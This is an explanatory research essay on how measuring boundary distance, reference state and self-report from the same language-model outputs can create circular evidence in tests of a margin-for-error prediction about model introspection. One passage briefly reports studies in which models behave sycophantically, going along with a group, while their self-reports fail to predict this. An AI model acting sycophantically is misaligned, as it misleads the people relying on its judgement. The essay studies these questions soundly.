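# Circularity when boundary distance and a language model's self-report come from the same outputs

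## The margin-for-error prediction and the measurements that test it

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A self-report is the model's answer to a question about itself, such as which of two options it prefers, how sure it is of an answer, or what it would do in some situation. Researchers score self-reports against a measurement of the model's actual state or behaviour. The results so far are mixed. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models saw the exact test questions and predicted their own rates of behaviour on them, but the predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with the measured rates. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, reports that leading models have privileged access to their own dispositions, meaning information about themselves that an outsider who sees only the input could not recover.

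An average score doesn't show where a model's wrong reports fall. According to an argument from the theory of knowledge, they should fall mostly near a decision boundary, where a state changes category. A model that is nearly indifferent between A and B, for example, is close to a boundary. To test this prediction, an experimenter must measure how close each case is to the boundary. The easiest measure uses the same outputs that the report is derived from or scored against. This circularity can make errors cluster near the boundary through arithmetic alone, regardless of the model's self-knowledge.

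### The person who wakes up cold

The argument comes from Timothy Williamson, who published it in a 1996 article, "Cognitive Homelessness", and then in the book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). In *Where Did It Come From?* (2022), he traces it to earlier work on things that people cannot tell apart, such as a long row of rods in which each looks the same length as its neighbours, although anyone can tell the first from the last.

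The margin-for-error argument is directed against luminosity. A condition is luminous if whoever is in it is in a position to know that they are. Being in pain and feeling cold are the usual candidates. According to Berker's *Luminosity Regained*, a person who is in a position to know something will know it if they do what they can to settle the question.

Now take someone who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends closely to whether she feels cold. Divide the morning into milliseconds. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out four claims about it, which in plain words are these:

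- **Luminosity:** if she feels cold at a given moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
- **Margin for error:** if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next.
- **Beginning:** she feels cold at dawn.
- **End:** she does not feel cold at noon.

These claims cannot all be true. She feels cold at dawn, so luminosity implies that she knows it. The margin-for-error claim then implies that she still feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating this reasoning about twenty million times over a six-hour morning leads to the false conclusion that she feels cold at noon. She feels cold at dawn and not at noon by stipulation, so either luminosity or the margin-for-error claim must be false. Williamson keeps the margin for error and gives up luminosity, which means that at some moment she feels cold without being in a position to know it. Weatherson (2004)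 points out in *Luminous Margins* that such moments are always borderline cases.

Williamson defends the margin for error by appealing to safety, the principle that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person could not easily have been wrong. Berker objects that safety alone does not establish the margin, because it rules out only false *belief* in similar cases. If someone stops believing that she feels cold at the same millisecond she stops feeling cold, she never has a false belief and so does not violate safety.

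Srinivasan fills the gap with a psychological premise that someone who believes a thing in one situation is at least somewhat disposed to believe it in a very similar situation. For example, anyone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks "that's a lot of marbles" is disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. So even if the woman stops believing on time, she could easily have gone on believing a moment too long, and that possibility is enough to keep her belief just before she stopped from being knowledge.

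A second version of the argument replaces belief with degrees of confidence, partly to answer philosophers who hold that feeling cold is tied to believing that one feels cold. Goldstein and Waxman (2020), in *Losing confidence in luminosity*, give it a numerical form. Coldness runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and a person feels cold when the value is above some cutoff, say 0.5. Her confidence that she feels cold counts as similar in two cases if their coldness differs by less than 0.02. Under the safety principle for this version, she knows she feels cold only if she feels cold in every case where her confidence is similar.

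At 0.51 she feels cold but doesn't know it, because her confidence is similar at 0.50, where she doesn't feel cold. At 0.52 the nearest case of not feeling cold is 0.02 away, so the principle no longer rules out knowledge. In this model she fails to know that she feels cold in one of the fifty cases in which she does. The width of that range comes entirely from the stipulated 0.02, and a person with coarser confidence would fail to know in more cases. Goldstein and Waxman come to doubt the confidence principle, but they still reject luminosity, on the simpler ground that knowledge requires high confidence.

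### From knowledge to error rates

Something similar might hold for a language model, whose preferences can have boundaries that an experimenter can find. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) offers a model a fixed sum now or a larger sum later, and repeatedly halves the range of possible later sums until it finds the amount at which the choice flips. The model takes the later sum when it is just above that amount and the earlier sum when it is just below.

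Suppose the process that produces the model's report about its preference is not perfectly fine-grained, so very similar states tend to give the same report. The model will then tend to report the same preference just either side of the point where its preference flips, and one of those reports will be wrong. Far from the flip point, an error of the same size leaves the report correct because similar states there have the same preference. Wrong reports should therefore become more common as the state approaches the flip point.

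This prediction is about error rates, while the margin-for-error principle is about knowledge, which someone can lack without making any errors. Srinivasan describes a character, Henrietta, who watches a full glass drain and believes that it is at least half empty exactly when it is, so she never makes a mistake. But her confidence climbs steeply as the halfway mark approaches. When the glass is 49% empty, she is already 79% confident of something false, just below the 80% at which she would believe it. Srinivasan argues that when the glass reaches exactly half, she still doesn't know that it has. If that is right, a model could report its states without error at the boundary and still lack knowledge there.

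A model that answers questions about itself at random has a flat error rate, yet it trivially satisfies the margin-for-error principle because it has no knowledge for the principle to restrict. A rise in errors near the boundary would not prove the principle, since someone who rejects it can agree that close cases are hard. An experiment can instead provide evidence about the premise that extends the argument from people to models, which is that similar states lead to similar reports. Srinivasan's argument requires only a *possible* nearby mistake, but an experimenter has to count actual mistakes, and so must also assume that a model disposed to make them will sometimes do so over many cases.

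*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that models are less accurate at comparing two quantities when the quantities are close. This is evidence of the expected pattern, but only in a related task, because the models were answering questions about things like lengths rather than describing themselves.

### Logits, temperature and the choice of a token

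Before producing each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. Suppose the prompt asks for A or B, the logit of "A" is 2.4, the logit of "B" is 2.0, and every other token scores too low to matter. The logit margin is the difference, 0.4.

A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities. It divides each logit by a setting called the temperature, T, raises *e* to each result, and divides each of these by their sum. With two options this simplifies to

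P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T)),

where m is the logit of A minus the logit of B. Only the difference matters: logits of 12.4 and 12.0 would give the same probabilities. At temperature 1 the margin of 0.4 gives A a probability of 0.60. At temperature 0.5 it rises to 0.69, and at temperature 2 it falls to 0.55. A higher temperature pulls the options towards equal chances.

The program then has to pick a token. If it samples, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 it writes "A" about 60 times in 100. If it uses greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token and writes "A" every time. Temperature makes no difference to the greedy choice, because dividing both logits by the same positive number leaves their order alone. (A temperature of zero is the conventional way to ask for greedy decoding.)

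Greedy decoding should give the same output on every run, but it often doesn't when the top two logits are nearly equal, because rounding can reverse their order. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran a small model on 100 school mathematics problems in two 16-bit number formats. The outputs diverged on 59 of them. In 30 of those 59, the margin between the top two logits was exactly zero at the token where the outputs diverged. In matched cases where the outputs agreed, the median margin was about 5.9.

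*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) describes how, even within one number format, a model's answer may depend on how many other prompts the computer processes in the same batch. So if an experimenter uses the greedy choice to decide which option a model "really" prefers, the result is least stable at the boundary, and some self-reports there will be scored as wrong because of a rounding error in the answer they are compared with.

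### Three measurements

Any test of the prediction needs three things for each case.

The first is the **reference state**, the measurement of the model's state that the experimenter scores the report against. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) used the probabilities that 21 open models give to strings of text as the direct measure of what each model knows about language. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the reference state is a measured rate of behaviour.

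The second is the **self-report**, which may be a word or a number. In one common form, verbal confidence, the experimenter shows the model a question with the model's own answer and asks for the probability that the answer is correct. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses such a prompt. The term "self-report" does not imply introspection here, even when the report is accurate. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) calls a self-report introspective only if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it describes. Accuracy alone is easier to achieve. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined tests in which models predict labels derived from their own internal activity, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well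 as the models.

The third is the **boundary distance**, which measures how far the case is from the point where the category changes. Experimenters usually compute it from outputs because they already have them. The table shows the four usual measures for the example above and for a clearer preference, both at temperature 1.

| Measure | How to compute it | Logits 2.4 and 2.0 | Logits 5.0 and 2.0 |
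|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | Top logit minus the second | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Probability gap | Top probability minus the second | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Entropy | −Σ p log₂ p over the options; *high* means close to the boundary | 0.97 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Sample agreement | Share of repeated answers that match the most common one | about 0.60 | about 0.95 |

The sample-agreement figures are the values that a very large number of samples would give. With ten samples, the measure changes in steps of 0.1, and chance alone can shift it by 0.1 or 0.2.

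With two options and a fixed temperature, all four measures depend only on the size of the difference between the two logits, so they rank cases in the same order, apart from sampling noise. An experimenter who finds the predicted pattern with the logit margin therefore gains no independent evidence by finding it again with entropy. With longer answers, the measures no longer all rank cases in the same order. Two sampled sentences can also differ in wording but have the same meaning, so some researchers use semantic entropy, which, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, groups answers that mean the same before computing the entropy.

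*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), which studies how a model trades points against pain and pleasure, defines an "internal decision signal" as the logit of the token "2" minus the logit of "3". One of its "behavioural readouts" is the probability of "2" when only those two digits count. This is the two-option softmax again, so the internal signal determines the behavioural readout. The study wasn't testing self-knowledge, so the overlap may be harmless for its purpose, but it would be a problem in a test of the margin-for-error prediction.

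### All three from P(yes)

In the simplest version of the circular test, an experimenter asks a model, "Do you prefer A to B?", and records P(yes), the probability of "yes" when "yes" and "no" are the only options. The reference state is "prefers A" if P(yes) is above 0.5 and "prefers B" if it is below. The boundary distance is how far P(yes) is from 0.5. The self-report is a single "yes" or "no", sampled at temperature 1.

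If P(yes) is 0.55 for a pair of options, the reference state is "prefers A", but the model answers "no" 45% of the time, and those reports are wrong. If P(yes) is 0.95 for another pair, only 5% of reports are wrong. Errors are more common near the boundary, as the prediction requires. But a weighted coin would produce the same percentages, so the pattern does not show that the model has limited insight into its own preferences.

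If the experimenter switches to greedy decoding, the model answers "yes" whenever P(yes) is above 0.5 and "no" whenever it is below. Leaving aside exact ties and rounding, every report is then correct regardless of distance, and the pattern disappears. The model, its preferences and P(yes) for every pair are the same in both runs, which differ only in the decoding setting.

A probability of this kind can be a useful measure. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts a model to judge whether a given response is true or false and takes P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) as its confidence. Researchers can use that number to test whether confident answers tend to be right without circularity, because the correct answer to a factual question doesn't depend on the model's probabilities. The test becomes circular when the question is about the model and the same number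 also determines which answer counts as correct.

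## Deciding whether the reported state is more than the model's outputs

Whether the "no" answers in the circular test are wrong depends on what "prefers A" means. If the phrase only describes how often the model gives each answer, an occasional "no" is part of that tendency, not an error in the model's self-report. If it describes something inside the model that leads to the answers, a "no" may be a false report.

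Researchers use "preference" and similar words for at least three things: a tendency to produce certain outputs, an internal condition that causes those outputs, and a trait that lasts across contexts. The definition determines whether getting boundary distance and the self-report from the same outputs is a flaw in the measurement or a result of what the state is.

### A tendency to choose A

On the simplest definition, "prefers A" means "outputs A more than half the time". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), for example, restricts the model to a single token, counts that token as a revealed preference, and takes the gap between logits as the basic quantity. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) also defines a preference as a disposition to choose, but it attaches a consequence to the choice: each of its 20 models had to start on whichever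 of two tasks or questions it picked.

If the state is an output tendency, an experimenter can legitimately compute it from outputs, because there is nothing else to measure. The same logits can also supply the boundary distance, but not the report, because a "yes" drawn from them is only another sample of the tendency. For a report to be capable of error, it has to be a separate answer *about* the tendency, such as a reply to "How often would you choose A?" A model that replies "nearly always" when it picks A 55% of the time is wrong even under this definition of the state.

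"More than half the time" also doesn't specify which prompts count. Wang and colleagues found large position biases in several models, meaning that the order of the options affected the choice. Suppose a model picks A 70% of the time when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. It prefers A on average, picking it 55% of the time across both orders, but an experimenter who always lists A second will conclude that it prefers B. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and estimated the position bias separately from the preferences.

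### A condition that causes the choice

A preference could instead be a state inside the model that makes it choose A. The outputs are then only evidence of that state, and random variation in them is measurement error.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to choose products for 100 fictitious characters. Each character had hidden weights on five features, such as the noise and price of a washing machine, and the training data showed only the choices. The researchers estimated the weights behind the model's own choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model to state them as numbers. Early in training, the model's choices followed the hidden weights well (correlation 0.82), but its stated weights hardly matched the ones behind its choices (0.25). That match later rose to 0.83, although the researchers never trained the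 model to report its weights.

They then built 32 models that reported accurately and 32 that didn't, and scored how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of scores were more alike in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34 against 0.08. Atkinson and colleagues treat this as evidence of grounding, which means that the report arises from the process it describes. (All the accurate models were built on one version of the base model and all the inaccurate ones on another, so some other difference between those two versions could explain part of the gap.)

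When the state is an internal condition, a researcher looking for self-knowledge hopes to find that the model's choices and its self-report share an internal cause, so this isn't a flaw. But a shared output is a problem, because a model that picks A and is then asked in the same conversation which option it prefers can copy the answer from the text above. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes such cases from introspection by requiring that the state's influence on the report "should not route through the model's sampled outputs".

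Some researchers require more than a causal link between the state and the report. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models can report their own temperature setting. A prompt such as "generate a crazy sentence" often led a model to report a high temperature when the setting was low. Models were also no better at judging the temperature of their own sentences than models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. A study of the internal condition should therefore specify whether a causal link is enough or whether the report must also be more accurate than an outsider's guess.

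### A trait that lasts across contexts

Words such as "cautious" and "sycophantic" usually describe something that lasts beyond one choice. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires about specific behaviours and then tested those behaviours, either in the same conversation or in a separate one. The models' stated intentions correlated at 0.47 with their sycophancy (here, going along with a group) in the same conversation, but the correlation collapsed in separate conversations.

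Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two explanations for a link between a model's self-report and its behaviour. In common-cause coupling, a stable state of the model shapes both. In context priming, the model behaves consistently because its earlier answers are still in its context. When a study measures a trait, the trait is that stable state, so a link created by a shared conversation is a measurement flaw.

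The sycophancy result may not show a failure of self-knowledge, however. The models' sycophantic behaviour did not reproduce across sessions at all, so there may have been no lasting trait to report. Implicit bias reproduced almost perfectly, and its correlation with the reports persisted when the two were measured separately. But the correlation was inverse (−0.59 within a single conversation), so models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave *more* stereotyped answers. A report and a behaviour can therefore be correlated through a common cause even when the report is inaccurate.

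Other studies of traits also find that self-reports match behaviour poorly. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that training models to follow instructions makes their self-reported traits more stable, but that these traits do not reliably predict behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models on four traits, and self-reports still predicted behaviour poorly even though the scenarios were derived from the questionnaire statements. Neither result shows where the errors fall relative to the trait's boundary, because that would require measuring each model's distance from it. That distance is an average over many contexts, so the logit margin on one prompt does not measure it.

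### When the feeling is the belief

Philosophers have argued over a similar choice in how to define people's feelings. The margin-for-error argument treats feeling cold and believing that one feels cold as separate states that may not match. Weatherson describes a man, Mr Davis, who sits by a window as his apartment slowly warms up. The same brain state constitutes both his feeling cold and his belief that he feels cold.

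Whether Mr Davis knows that he feels cold in the last millisecond of feeling cold depends on how one states the safety requirement. Weatherson compares two versions:

- **Content-safety:** a belief is safe if the proposition believed is true in all similar cases.
- **Belief-safety:** a belief is safe if *that very belief* is true in all similar cases.

Content-safety and belief-safety differ because Weatherson identifies a belief with the part of the brain that realises it, and the same part could have held a different content. Suppose Mr Davis correctly guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438. The sum is 438 in every possible case, so the guess passes content-safety, although it is clearly not knowledge. It fails belief-safety because the same part of his brain could easily have held the content that the sum is 338. Weatherson takes this as a reason to prefer belief-safety.

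The results are reversed for the feeling of cold. One millisecond after the last moment at which Mr Davis feels cold, the proposition "I feel cold" is false, so his belief fails content-safety. It passes belief-safety because by then the belief has either disappeared with the feeling or taken on a new, true content. Mr Davis can therefore know that he feels cold in one millisecond and not feel cold in the next. This contradicts the margin-for-error premise, which only content-safety supports.

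Similarly, a language model's report can't be wrong if the preference is an output tendency and the report is the greedy choice from the same logits, because those logits determine both. This is why the errors disappeared when the experimenter in the circular test switched to greedy decoding. Neither the errors nor the perfect score is evidence about the model's self-knowledge.

A separately generated report has no such protection. Weatherson distinguishes beliefs that consist in the feeling from "judgemental" beliefs, which a person forms by inwardly observing the feeling and which may be in a different part of the brain. He concedes that the argument against luminosity may well work for judgemental beliefs, and that a belief that merely describes the feeling violates every kind of safety requirement.

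In *Luminosity Guaranteed*, Barz defends a stronger link, in which the belief contains the experience the way a quotation contains the quoted word, so nobody can hold the belief without having the experience. But a model can write "I prefer A" whatever state it is in, so a written report doesn't contain the preference in Barz's sense.

Early in training, Atkinson and colleagues' models chose well but reported badly. This is direct evidence that choosing and reporting are separate, because such a gap would be impossible if they were the same thing.

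### When the belief stops on time

Berker's objection requires the belief that one feels cold to stop exactly when the feeling does. This could happen even if the two are not identical, provided they are constitutively connected, meaning that for someone who has reflected fully, part of what it is to feel cold is to believe that one does. In his view, Williamson's argument works only if the feeling or the belief can occur without the other even after ideal reflection, and no defender of luminosity would grant that.

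Srinivasan replies that the woman could easily have gone on believing a moment too long. Srinivasan is assuming that the woman's belief could vary while her feeling stayed fixed, and accepts that this assumption is false if Berker's constitutive connection exists. Goldstein and Waxman agree that arguments about all-or-nothing belief don't work against people who accept such a connection.

If the report is generated separately, an experimenter can try to keep the measured preference fixed, as the premise describes, and vary the report by rewording the question about it. If the model's choices stay the same but its reports flip with the wording, it could easily have reported wrongly. Berker's possibility also remains open, since training might produce a model whose reports switch exactly where its choices do, but that would be a fact about the model that an experiment could discover.

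*Don't Ask* (2026) found that asking a model to rate a state shifts the state that researchers are probing. A report that looks wrong may therefore correctly describe the new state.

### Almost believing

Srinivasan's other reply uses the confidence version of safety, which is meant to hold even if feeling cold and believing that one feels cold are constitutively linked. Even if a person stops believing she feels cold exactly when the feeling stops, she may be almost as confident of it a moment later, when it is false.

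Berker objects that this counts a person as unreliable even when her confidence tracks her feelings perfectly. In his example, her confidence that she feels cold falls in step with the feeling and drops below the level needed for belief just as she stops feeling cold. Srinivasan answers that someone like this isn't ideally reliable. If a man's confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the fraction that is full, he will be 20% confident when the glass is a fifth full, even though anyone can see that it isn't half full.

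Srinivasan also describes Mirra, who looks at a row of real barns with a row of fake ones behind it. Mirra needs 70% confidence to believe something. She is 70% confident that the front row are barns and 69% confident about the back row, so she has no false belief, but Srinivasan finds it odd to say that Mirra knows the front row are barns. Srinivasan acknowledges that comparisons with glasses and barns may not apply if feeling cold simply *is* believing that one feels cold.

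Goldstein and Waxman think both sides have the wrong picture of ideal confidence. They define confidence in a claim as the chance that a person relies on it in nearby cases. An ideally reliable person relies on it in exactly the nearby cases where it is true. Suppose coldness is measured from 0 to 1, she feels cold above 0.7, nearby cases lie within 0.1, and knowledge requires confidence above 0.7. At a coldness of 0.72, the nearby cases run from 0.62 to 0.82, and she feels cold in 60% of them. Her ideal confidence that she feels cold is therefore 0.6, which is too low for knowledge. She doesn't know that she feels cold until her coldness passes 0.74.

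Goldstein and Waxman doubt the confidence version of safety because whether it holds depends on where the thresholds lie. Their own result also depends on a threshold. If the thresholds for feeling cold and for knowledge were both only 0.5, an ideally reliable person would be confident enough whenever she felt cold.

These arguments apply less well to models than the argument about possible mistakes does. In this debate, confidence means willingness to rely on a claim when deciding what to do. A model's probability of "yes" doesn't establish that willingness, though an experimenter might treat it as confidence. Even if it did, the argument would give no reason to expect errors, because a model, like Henrietta with her glass, could be nearly as confident on the wrong side of the boundary and still never report wrongly.

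Goldstein and Waxman define a model's confidence that it prefers A as the chance that it acts as if it prefers A in nearby cases. If the preference is a tendency in the model's outputs, that chance is almost the same quantity as the preference, so the claim that confidence is low near the boundary is true by definition.

### What to fix before collecting data

The prediction that similar states lead to similar reports needs a state that could occur without the matching report. An internal condition suits the prediction best because it is distinct from the report, but the experimenter must measure it by some means other than the outputs that serve as reports. An output tendency is easier to measure and still allows a test, provided that the report is a separate answer about the tendency. A lasting trait allows a test only after the experimenter has shown that the behaviour recurs across conversations.

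A study should commit to its definition before anyone sees the results. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of questioning shapes the gap between the preferences that models state and those that their choices reveal. An experimenter who can pick the method afterwards can, to some extent, pick the gap. The written plan should therefore cover:

- which of the three definitions applies, and what measurement stands for the state;
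- the prompts, the order of the options, the temperature and the cutoff that separates one category from the other;
- the wording of the report question, and whether the model can see its earlier choices when it answers;
- which shared causes count as part of self-knowledge and which count as contamination;
- what pattern of errors would count against the prediction.

For an output tendency, the core of such a plan might read: "The model prefers task A to task B if it picks A in more than half of 200 fresh conversations at temperature 1, with A listed first in half of them. In a new conversation that contains none of those choices, we ask the model which task it would pick more often. Its answer is the report, which is wrong if it names the task the model picked less often."

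The experimenter must still decide how to handle close cases. If a model's true rate of picking A is 52%, there is about a 30% chance that it will pick A in half or fewer of 200 conversations, and the experimenter will then score a correct report as wrong. Dropping all the close pairs would avoid the problem, but the prediction is about those pairs.

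## Tracing what the distance, the report and the score have in common

Close cases raise another problem for that plan, which fixes the reference state and the report but not the boundary distance. The obvious distance to use is how far the count of A is from 100. If the model with the true rate of 52% happens to pick A only 98 times, the correct report "A" counts as wrong, and the same chance result places this error only 2 from the boundary.

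An experimenter can catch this before collecting any data by writing down where each measurement comes from. The entry should give the model, the exact prompt, the conversations, the decoding setting, the part of the output that becomes the measurement, and anything from outside, such as an answer key. For this plan the core of the list is short:

| Measurement | Question to the model | Conversations | What the experimenter records |
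|---|---|---|---|
| Reference state | Choose task A or task B | 200 at temperature 1 | The task with the majority |
| Boundary distance | Choose task A or task B | The same 200 | How far the count of A is from 100 |
| Self-report | Which task would you pick more often? | One new conversation | The task that the model names |

The next step is to compare the entries two at a time.

- **Distance and report** share only the model and the pair of tasks. If both came from P(yes), as in the circular test, reports would be least stable at small distances by construction.
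- **Distance and reference state** share all 200 answers. Some overlap is unavoidable here, since the distance has to measure the same state, but the luck of these particular 200 draws is not part of the state. Taking each measurement from a different 100 conversations would separate them.
- **Report and reference state** share only the model and the tasks. If the model could copy its earlier choices, its reports would look accurate even at the boundary.

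The same exercise works on published methods. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* measures confidence in two ways. For verbal confidence, the researchers ask for a probability in the same conversation in which the model has just answered. For logit-based confidence, they use the true-or-false probability described earlier, which comes from a separate prompt that quotes the question and the answer. Both measurements depend on the text of the answer, but only the verbal one is taken within the conversation that produced it. The two also exclude different cases, because the researchers drop a verbal report if they can't extract a number from it, and a logit-based score if neither "True" nor "False" is among the model's top tokens. These exclusions belong on the list too, because the missing cases might be mostly close ones.

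### Five levels of sharing

The strongest overlap is a shared sampled answer. Suppose an experimenter asks "Do you prefer A to B?" ten times, takes the majority answer as the reference state, and picks one of the ten answers at random as the report. The report then helps determine the reference state it is scored against. With a 6–4 split, it is scored as wrong 40% of the time, and with a 10–0 split it is never scored as wrong.

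Two measurements that don't share an answer can still come from the same next-token distribution, the set of probabilities from which the model draws a token. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, propose a confidence score computed from this distribution. When a model writes "95", they average over all the digits it might have written, weighted by probability. Across four datasets, the score's rank correlation with the stated number averaged 0.89. The method is a sensible way to get a finer confidence score, but if an experimenter used it to measure boundary distance in a test of the same stated confidence, the distance would mostly repeat the report in finer detail.

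The next level is a shared activation. Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each token on the way to its output, and different outputs can depend on the same ones. Singh and colleagues discuss one way this could happen, called self-simulation. A model predicting some property of its own answer, such as the first letter, might internally compute the answer and derive the property from it. The prediction and the actual answer would then depend on much the same computation, even in separate conversations. Sharing at this level is hard to check for a single model. Atkinson and colleagues can test whether a report and a behaviour share a mechanism without judging what the report claims, but they caution that their method distinguishes groups of models, not individual ones.

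A shared prompt is a weaker link. In one experiment in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), models received an answer to a trivia question and stated the probability that it was correct. When the dataset's standard form of an answer differed from the first alternative on its list, the models gave the standard form a probability 0.15 higher on average, though both forms were correct. If the prompts for the distance and the report quote the answer in the same form, both measurements share this effect, even if they come from separate runs.

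Sharing only the model and the item is the weakest level, but it can still produce a strong association. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, sampled ten answers to each trivia question from a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and counted how many were correct. The count predicted whether the model answered correctly with an AUROC of 0.999. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing.) On most questions, the model was right all ten times or not at all. The count and the score also used the same answer key, so any mistakes in it would affect both.

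Training can also make two measurements depend on each other. Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence that matched the count, from 5% for no correct answers to 95% for ten. On new questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.55 to 0.77. This result was exploratory and came after the preregistered version of the training had failed. A distance based on repeated samples would be a poor independent check on that model's confidence, because the confidence targets used in training also came from repeated samples.

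Experimenters often ask for the report in a fresh context (a new conversation without the earlier answers). How much overlap this removes depends on whether they also change the prompt.

| What the measurements share | Fresh context, same prompt | Fresh context, different prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answer | No longer shared | No longer shared, unless the prompt quotes it |
| Next-token distribution | Still shared | No longer shared |
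| Activation | Still shared | Possibly still shared |
| Prompt | Still shared | Only any wording in common |
| Model and item | Still shared | Still shared |

With an identical prompt, the model computes the same probabilities again, apart from rounding, and only the random draw is new. A different prompt removes more of what the outputs have in common, but quoting the model's answer in it can bring back a shared activation. A model of this type processes text from left to right, so its activations at any point depend only on the text up to there. If that text is the same, the activations are the same whether the model generated the answer or the prompt supplied it.

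### Is verbal confidence a readout of the answer's logits?

An experimenter who computes boundary distance from the answer's logits and uses the model's stated confidence as the report needs to know how closely the two are linked. If a model computed its stated confidence directly from the logits, the distance and the report would overlap almost completely, whatever the prompts.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model computes its confidence only when asked for it or has already done so while processing the answer. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and ran further tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and on Magistral Small 24B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. The model first answered trivia questions. In a new prompt, the researchers then showed it each question with its answer and asked for one of ten confidence levels,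 from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

They began with steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations. To build the vector, they subtracted the average activations for 25 low-confidence answers from the average for 25 high-confidence ones. Adding the vector at the line break just after the answer raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. The request for a confidence level comes later in the prompt, so the model could not yet have processed it at the line break. Steering one token later or just before the answer had no effect.

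In a patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with uninformative averages, and the stated confidence dropped to the lowest level. Restoring the original activation at the line break alone, in a single layer, brought back about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token instead brought back none.

To rule out that the activation at the line break only encodes what the answer says, the researchers took the activation from a low-confidence case and put it into a high-confidence case about a different question. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The reverse swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between cases with similar confidence. Together these experiments are good evidence that the model stores a confidence signal just after the answer and retrieves it later. Confidence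 information may also reach the report by other routes. Erasing the signal at the line break had no effect in Magistral, possibly because its written reasoning carried the same information.

The stored signal also contains much more information than the log-probabilities (logarithms of the token probabilities) of the answer. In Gemma, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens explained only 4.9% of the variance in verbal confidence when both came from the same run (r = 0.23), and 8.4% when the confidence came from the later prompt (r = 0.29). Six summaries of the log-probabilities, including the lowest value and the first token's value, together explained 10%. Adding the activations at the line break raised the explained variance by 38 percentage points.

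At least in this setting, verbal confidence therefore doesn't just restate the answer's log-probabilities. Part of the unexplained variance comes from inconsistency in the reports, since the confidence levels from the two runs correlated at only 0.63. The correlation with log-probability was also lower within a single run than across runs, so sharing a run doesn't always show up as a higher correlation.

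### Why a low correlation does not prove independence

Logits may not supply an independent distance for testing verbal confidence, even if the two correlate weakly. Models state very few different numbers, and such coarse reports can correlate weakly even with a quantity that fully determines them. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values on an entire dataset, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%. Suppose the logit margins in a test follow a bell curve, and a model states 60% for the lowest twentieth of them and 95% for the rest. The margin determines every report, but the correlation between the two is only about 0.47.

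The logits and the report may also be separate, noisy readings of one internal signal. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) considers whether the difference between two answers' logits is a readout of a hidden variable containing noisy evidence about the task, or whether the logits reflect a rule-of-thumb score. If verbal confidence also depends on that hidden variable but picks up different noise, its correlation with the logit difference can still be low. For example, the correlation is 0.25 when the noise in each measurement has three times the signal's variance.

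Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found some evidence of a common source. They studied when models decline to answer, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each and four models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The study had four phases:

1. The models had to choose one of the four answers. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and, in a separate pass that quoted the answer, the model's verbal confidence.
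2. The same questions came with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. The researchers steered Gemma's internal confidence up or down.
4. The prompt told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold.

Both confidence measures came from the first phase, so the option to abstain could not have influenced them. Each predicted abstention in the second phase, and in all four language models each improved predictions made with the other. For GPT-4o, a statistical model with only control variables such as question difficulty had a fit of 0.04, where 0 means no improvement over predicting the average abstention rate. Adding either the answer's probability or verbal confidence raised the fit to 0.15, and adding both raised it to 0.22. Steering in the third phase moved Gemma's abstention rate between 66.5% and 7%, which suggests that an internal confidence signal helps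 cause the decision to abstain.

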